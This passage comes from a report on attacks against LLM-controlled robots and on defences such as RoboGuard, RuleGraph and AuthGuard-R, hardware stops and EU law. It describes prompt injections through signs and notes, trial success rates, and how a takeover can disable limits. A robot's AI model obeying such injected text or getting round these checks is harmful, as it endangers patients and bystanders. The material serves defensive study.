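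Other guardrails did only a little better. Wang and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, which use models trained to recognise unsafe requests or plans. When these checked text alone, harm fell to about 20%. Both did worse when they were also given the robot's camera image, and harm rose to 29% and 32% when they checked the order before planning began. The researchers think the image diluted the warning signs in the text. The result casts doubt on whether a guardrail can use the image to notice a hazard that the order doesn't mention.

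In the trial where GPT-4o blocked nearly half the safe tasks, RoboGuard let through 39 of 100 unsafe tasks and blocked 21 of 83 safe ones. The paper reporting this trial promotes a rival guardrail, SafeGate, so its choice of tasks may not have been neutral. But the 25% false-alarm rate is far above the zero in RoboGuard's own trials, which makes it more likely that the safe tasks in RoboGuard's trials were too easy.

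Guardrails can also mishandle orders that mix harmful and harmless jobs. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. RoboGuard accepted the dangerous part, while another guardrail, SafePlan, refused the whole order, including the mitt. The researchers found that RoboGuard's rules could be incomplete or wrong on long orders like this.

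Their own system, RuleGraph, splits an order into parts, judges each one in the context of the whole, and plans only for the acceptable parts. It also looks for parts that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The planner has to explain how its plan avoids harm, but the model that judges the plan isn't given the explanation, so a persuasive argument can't get a harmful plan approved. On 97 long orders that mixed safe and harmful parts, no attack succeeded and the robot completed the safe part 83.5% of the time. These results come from RuleGraph's developers, just as RoboGuard's first results came from its own developers, and an outside test could lower them too.

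### When a safe order serves a thief

A burglar who asks a home robot to carry a laptop to the hall would probably get past both PROTEA and RoboGuard. PROTEA's judge would classify the request as an ordinary chore, and RoboGuard's three general rules don't cover it. Yeke and colleagues' benchmark includes theft and trespassing among its 18 kinds of harm, but its examples of these reveal the bad intention with words such as "conceal", which a careful thief would leave out.

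Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, argue that a robot should check authority separately from safety. In their example, an operator asks a hospital robot to take a package of medicine from the pharmacy to nurse station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a notice saying that station 101 is closed and that packages should go to station 103. The route to 103 is safe, so a safety check would not block it, but the operator never authorised a delivery there.

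AuthGuard-R turns the original request into a structured mission that names the robot, lists the permitted actions, objects and places, limits things like speed, and sets a time when permission ends. The operator reads and confirms the mission, and the software signs it with the operator's private key. If anyone changes the mission afterwards, the signature no longer matches, and only someone with the key can make a new one.

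The LLM can still plan the job however it likes. Before the robot carries out an action, conventional software translates the action into the same format as the mission and compares the two. A separate safety check must also approve it:

the robot acts only if the action is authorised AND safe

Every piece of information is also labelled with its source. The robot can use text from the camera to learn that a door is closed, but not to change its destination. Ye and colleagues found that LLMs often ignore such labels, but here ordinary software outside the model enforces them. The robot in the hospital should stop or ask the operator, who can sign a new mission for station 103 if the notice is genuine.

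Riskier actions can require approval from more people. One operator's approval might be enough for a public corridor, while a restricted room also requires a supervisor's. Each entry in the system's log depends on the one before, so later edits can be detected if someone has stored a recent entry elsewhere. After an incident, an investigator could see who had authorised the job and which source had tried to alter it.

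### 109 rejections and one missing condition

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 unauthorised actions designed to break no safety rule, such as fetching the wrong object or reusing a mission meant for another robot. A safety check alone therefore let all 11 through. AuthGuard-R blocked all 11 and allowed all seven legitimate actions.

They then tried to make two language models depart from a signed mission, using text that appeared to come from sources such as a printed note or an audio transcript. Some of the text followed a fixed template, and another model wrote the rest, revising it after each reply.

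| Planner | Attack text | Trials where the planner obeyed it | Rejected by AuthGuard-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Revised | 36 of 60 | 36 |

The attacks led the planners to propose unauthorised actions in 109 of 240 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109. The researchers rightly excluded the trials where the planner proposed no such action, since there was nothing for AuthGuard-R to reject.

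Haiku, the more resistant planner, still picked the wrong object in all ten fixed-text trials of attacks meant to cause that error. These were ten of its 11 failures, so its average failure rate of 18% would badly understate the risk for a robot whose main job is fetching things.

The perfect score is not very surprising, because a plan that contains station 103 doesn't match a mission that allows station 101, however cleverly the notice is worded. Further trials of the same kind would add little. Whether the mission matches what the operator meant is more important, and the gate failed once on this during development. The robot was supposed to return to base only if its battery was low, but nobody had put that condition in the mission, so the gate accepted an unwarranted return. When the researchers added the condition and tried the same action again, the gate rejected it.

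They have not yet tested the system in a robot simulator or on a physical robot. The evidence on ordinary use is also limited. Seven legitimate actions without a mistake would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to 35%. A person at home may not want to confirm a structured mission every time they ask for a cup of tea. If they sign a broad mission to avoid this, an attacker could make the robot do anything that mission allows.

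The burglar with the laptop would need the owner's key or a signed mission that already covered the job. That is a real obstacle for a stranger in the hall, but not for someone who has stolen the means of signing. The Ecovacs intruders did something similar when they logged in as the owner with reused passwords. Chepuri and Srivastava exclude stolen keys and dishonest operators from their guarantees.

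### What each check has to trust

Each of these defences moves trust away from the planner, but it has to put that trust somewhere else.

| Defence | Judging model | Description of the scene | Record of who gave the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEA | Judges every action and updates the scene | Needed throughout | Not used |
| RoboGuard | Writes the specific rules | Needed to write them | Not used |
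| AuthGuard-R | Not used to check authority | Needed for facts such as the robot's location | Essential, along with the signing key |

A judging model can miss the same hazards as the planner, even if the attacker can't communicate with it. RoboGuard's trials used GPT-4o both to plan and to write the rules, so if the planner misses a hazard, the copy that writes the rules may miss it too. Using a different model might help, though the PROTEA results show that some would be much worse at judging plans.

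The scene description is the weakest point that PROTEA and RoboGuard share. HarmPlan supplied an accurate description from a simulator, but a real robot has to build its own from cameras and other sensors. Forged readings like those in the RIPA experiments could leave both guardrails checking plans against a false description, even if their reasoning was sound. AuthGuard-R is less exposed, because a false reading can't change the signed destination. But if a robot at station 103 registers its location as 101, the gate could approve a delivery to the wrong place. AuthGuard-R also has difficulty with false warnings that only make a robot stop, because a robot must be allowed to stop in an emergency.

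Using several checks together would help, but by less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. In their developers' trials, PROTEA's whole-plan check with GPT-4o-mini missed 6% of malicious plans, and RoboGuard missed 2.3% of RoboPAIR's attacks. If their errors were independent, an attack would get past both about 0.14% of the time (0.06 × 0.023). But if one attack in a hundred hid the hazard from the scene description, both checks would miss it, and the combined miss rate would be at least 1%. False alarms would also add up. With false-alarm rates of 9.4% for PROTEA's check and 25% for RoboGuard, as in the SafeGate comparison, the pair would stop about 32% of harmless plans if their errors were independent. Nobody has yet tested AuthGuard-R with RoboGuard, which Chepuri and Srivastava leave for future work.

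All three designs also assume that every command passes through the check, which isn't true after a takeover of the motor computer.

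## Protections that do not rely on the AI, and what the law requires

Some protections can still work after such a takeover because they restrict the robot's movement no matter who ordered it. Barez argues that robots need a physical emergency brake for when the AI fails, and zones around people that the robots' arms cannot enter. Other protections, such as signed updates, make it harder for an attacker to gain control.

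### Limits on speed, force and place

The energy of a moving robot depends on its mass m and its speed v:

E = ½mv²

A speed limit makes a collision much less harmful because a slower robot has far less kinetic energy. A 40 kg humanoid has 80 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second but only 5 at half a metre per second. A force limit caps how hard the robot can push or squeeze once it is touching someone, but neither limit makes contact safe if the robot is holding a knife.

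A restricted zone is an area that the robot, or one of its arms, may not enter. A protective stop halts the robot automatically, for example when a scanner detects a person too close, while an emergency stop needs somebody to press a button. Both kinds of stop need space to work. The robot keeps going for a reaction time t before it brakes, then slows at a rate a, so it travels:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

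A stop is much more effective on a slow robot. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 1.4 metres to stop, while one moving at half a metre per second needs about 16 centimetres. The braking figures are only illustrative.

Legged robots are harder to stop safely. Cutting the power halts a wheeled robot, but a humanoid needs its motors to stay upright and could fall on someone nearby. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and allows it to trigger protective movements. A humanoid might kneel, but kneeling takes balance. If the main computer controls balance, the emergency stop depends on a computer the attacker may have taken over.

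Limits on speed, location and force wouldn't stop a hijacked hospital robot from giving a patient the wrong medicine if it drove slowly, kept to the permitted corridor and handed over the package gently. A check on whether anyone authorised the delivery might catch the error. The robot could also film the patient while standing still, and might keep filming after an emergency stop if the stop cuts power only to the motors.

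### What an attacker can still switch off

Many robots store their limits as settings on the main computer. An attacker with full control of that computer can raise the speed limit, erase a restricted zone or disable collision detection. The attacker can also delete logs, block updates and ignore a stop command that arrives through an app. On the Vision 60, an attacker could cut the operator's app off from the robot.

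A safety limit survives an attack on the main computer only if that computer cannot change it. A stop button can break the circuit that powers the motors. A separate safety controller can read its own scanner and cut the power. The motors can also be too weak to do much damage, and this protection is the hardest to hack.

Separate hardware isn't enough if the main computer can send it new settings, because an attacker would change those first. *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by the compliance company IBF Solutions, describes a forthcoming European standard, EN 50742, that would require strong authentication before anyone can change safety settings such as a maximum motor speed. A buyer can ask the manufacturer whether software with full privileges on the main computer could alter a limit or cancel a stop.

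### Signatures, keys and networks

Four further protections limit who can change the robot's software or send it commands. With signed updates, the robot installs only software that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. If each robot has its own key, an attacker who extracts one can't use it on the others. Authenticated commands carry proof of which account or device sent them. Network separation isolates the robot from other computers and its internal parts from outsiders.

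| Protection | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Backdoor | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and force limits, restricted zones | Reduce physical harm | Reduce physical harm | Reduce physical harm | Same, if the main computer can't change them |
| Protective stop on separate hardware | Halts dangerous movement | Halts dangerous movement | Halts dangerous movement | Same, if the main computer can't override it |
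| Signed updates | No effect | No effect | Block a model swapped after signing | Block altered firmware, but not other flaws |
| Separate key for each robot | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits the spread from one robot to others |
| Authenticated commands | Block strangers, but not people with access | Block forged sensor data if sensors sign it too, but not signs or sounds | No effect | Block forged commands, but not those from a hijacked computer |
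| Separated networks | Block some remote orders, but not speech nearby | Block some forged data, but not signs or sounds | No effect | Block some routes in, but not Bluetooth |

These four protections do least against prompt injection. A sign reaches the model through the robot's own camera, and the planner then sends a properly authenticated command, so every cryptographic check succeeds.

A signature also proves only who approved the software. Amazon released the tampered version of its coding assistant through its own release process, and a robot maker that unknowingly bought a backdoored model would sign that too. Separate keys are similarly weak if the manufacturer guards them badly. Each G1 EDU had its own key, but Unitree's cloud service would unlock it for any account.

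Even after a successful attack, network separation can keep an intruder on the robot from reaching the company's financial systems. Recorded Future also advises companies to watch for robots sending data to foreign internet addresses. This could expose spying, which limits on a robot's movement would not prevent.

### Testing before deployment

Developers can rehearse attacks in a simulator before a robot works near people. The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026) describes a tool for Nvidia's robot simulator. Developers load their own robot and its intended job, then run scenarios such as misleading images, hijacked commands and tampered AI models. They check whether the robot departs from its task or leaves its permitted area. They can repeat the tests whenever the software changes, which matters because a new version of a model might act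 on text that did not affect the old one.

VicOne based the scenarios partly on a contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, where 16 teams solved challenges a total of 25 times. Teams solved every challenge except one, which involved cryptography and firmware. The results don't measure how vulnerable robots are, because organisers normally design contest challenges to be solvable and the article doesn't give the number of failed attempts. The article also relies on statements from VicOne, which sells a fuller version of the tool.

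A simulator can test only the attacks that somebody has thought of. Testers could instead assume an attack has worked, take full control of the main computer, and order the robot to drive too fast, enter a forbidden zone and ignore its stop button, with a dummy in place of a person. If the limits hold, it matters much less which sign or sentence an attacker might one day use against the model. This test needs the physical robot, because a simulation can't establish that pressing the stop button actually cuts the power. The Machinery Regulation helps by requiring manufacturers to let users test the safety functions where applicable.

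### What to do when a robot misbehaves

Recorded Future recommends that companies write a plan for "emergency robot removal" and work out the cost of the downtime before they need it. The order of the steps matters:

1. Stop the robot with a physical control, because an attacker may have the app. Keep people away until it has no power to move.
2. Isolate it from every connection, including Bluetooth and any mobile link, and suspend its cloud access. Check other robots of the same model.
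3. Copy the logs before anyone resets the machine. The most useful records for an AI-controlled robot are the images, sound and text that reached the model, along with the plan it produced. Logs held elsewhere are more trustworthy than those on the robot, which an intruder could have edited.
4. Restore the software from a trusted, signed copy, and change the passwords and keys. A hijacked computer may only pretend to update itself, so a technician may have to reinstall everything by cable. If the model had a backdoor from the start, reinstalling the same model will bring it back.
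5. Report the incident to the manufacturer and, where appropriate, to the police or the national cybersecurity authority.

Switching the power off can destroy evidence in the robot's temporary memory. That loss is acceptable if anyone is in danger, but it is a good reason to store records outside the robot from the beginning. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* (2026) advertises a monitoring service that keeps such records but gives no results from real incidents.

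### What a household can do

A family can't fit its own safety controller, but it can choose a robot that is light, slow and easy to switch off. The preamble to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, calls prompt installation of security updates one of the most important things users can do, so owners should leave automatic updates on. They should also use a password they don't use anywhere else, which would have stopped the Ecovacs intruders if the company's explanation is right.

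Putting the robot on a guest Wi-Fi network keeps it away from the family's laptops if it is hijacked. The owner can also turn off Bluetooth after setting up the robot, if the product allows it. Switching the robot off or covering its camera protects privacy better than trusting a setting in the app. Connecting a robot to the door locks is a poor idea unless someone has to approve each unlocking on a separate device.

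Buyers should ask how long the manufacturer will supply updates. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers will have to state at the time of purchase when support ends, and support must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Anyone who sells a robot should wipe its data and remove it from their account. The new owner should reset it and check that the previous owner no longer has access.

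### What EU law requires, and when

Neither of the two main EU laws on these protections applies in full yet.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | Design and update duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

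Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must already report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively using. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, and details within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month of the detailed notice for an incident. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. The Ecovacs hijackings did not become widely known for five months. If a manufacturer learned of a similar attack on a product in the EU today, it would probably have to alert the authorities within a day, but it would not have to tell the press.

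The duty doesn't cover every flaw that researchers disclose. The G1 and Vision 60 flaws, for example, aren't publicly known to have been used in an attack. Anyone, including the manufacturer or an owner, may report such flaws voluntarily.

From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, control access, protect commands and software from unauthorised changes, and provide security updates. Shared keys like those behind UniPwn would be very hard to justify under these rules. But robots already on sale may stay vulnerable for years. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, products placed on the market before that date are exempt from the design rules, although their manufacturers must still report attacks.

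The Machinery Regulation, which concerns physical danger, will require manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any interference with its software. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command, and the emergency stop must work in every operating mode.

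But many robots fall outside it. It excludes machines specially designed for military or police use. It also excludes most household appliances that other EU product laws cover, probably including robot vacuums. It is unclear whether a humanoid sold to do housework counts as a household appliance. The Cyber Resilience Act would still cover a connected vacuum or humanoid, but it doesn't contain the same rules on emergency stops and dangerous movement.

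Manufacturers get no transition period in which they can choose between the old machinery rules and the new ones, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked for a delay to the cybersecurity provisions, which they considered unclear without agreed standards. One such standard, EN 50742, which should show manufacturers how to comply, was indeed still in its final vote when IBF Solutions updated its article on 5 October. But EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an August account from a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, still gives January 2027 as the starting date.

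The AI requirements will take longer. In July 2026, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI removed machinery from the direct high-risk duties of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission must now write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly does the job of mechanical safeguards, so a failure could kill someone. The Omnibus set the same August 2028 date for high-risk AI in other regulated products, so the change doesn't itself cause a delay. Whether the change weakens protection depends on what the Commission writes.

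### Standards and rules elsewhere

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect the robot's safety. It doesn't cover home robots, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. China's GB/T 45502-2025, which VicOne describes as a security baseline for service robots, is also voluntary, as the "T" in its name indicates.

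Recorded Future reported in May 2026 that US politicians were pushing for the government to designate Unitree a federal supply-chain risk. The proposed designation concerns who makes the robot, and a robot from an approved manufacturer could still follow malicious instructions on a sign.

### Orders that arrive through a camera or microphone

It is unclear how far the EU rules cover prompt injection. One part of the Machinery Regulation deals with devices that connect to the machine, but a cardboard sign neither connects to the robot nor corrupts its software. The requirement to withstand malicious attempts is broader and could well include a sign. After several years of published experiments, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. However, the requirement applies only if the result is hazardous, so it might cover a robot giving a patient the wrong medicine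 but would not cover one filming the patient.

Another rule forbids machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" from acting outside their "defined task and movement space". This could help against hijacking, but a robot whose model stays the same after sale may not be covered, even though it writes a new plan for every order. The rule would also achieve little if a manufacturer defined the task as "helping around the house", since that includes carrying a laptop to a thief.

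The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to protect commands against manipulation that the user hasn't authorised. A lawyer could argue that a sign manipulates the robot's commands because it changes what the motors do. The manufacturer could reply that the operator's order arrived intact and that every command came from the robot's own planner. The Act's preamble mentions data poisoning and adversarial attacks, but only in relation to AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

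The ban on known exploitable flaws is hard to apply to prompt injection, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned developers may never fully fix. If regulators treated prompt injection as a known exploitable flaw, nobody could lawfully sell a robot that takes orders through an LLM. They are more likely to treat it as a risk that manufacturers must reduce, which leaves open how much reduction is enough.

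### Who pays when a hijacked robot injures someone

The attacker is the obvious one to blame, but the victim may never identify them. Barez notes that the user, the robot's manufacturer or the company that trained the AI model could also be blamed, and that existing liability and consumer laws are untested in such cases. He argues that companies will put fast sales ahead of careful engineering until regulators assign liability.

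The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect in the robot helped to cause the injury, a hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The victim generally still has to show that the robot was defective. That should be fairly easy if every robot had the same key. It would be harder if the robot was tricked into obeying a sign, because a court would have to decide how much resistance to such tricks the public is entitled to expect.

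The victim would also need evidence. The Machinery Regulation requires records of changes to safety software to be kept for five years after each upload and, for self-evolving machines, data on decisions by software-based safety systems to be kept for one year. Both requirements exist solely so that manufacturers can prove compliance to the authorities, although a court might order a manufacturer to hand the records over. Neither record has to include what the planner saw or heard, so if a sign caused the injury, even complete logs could lack any trace of it.
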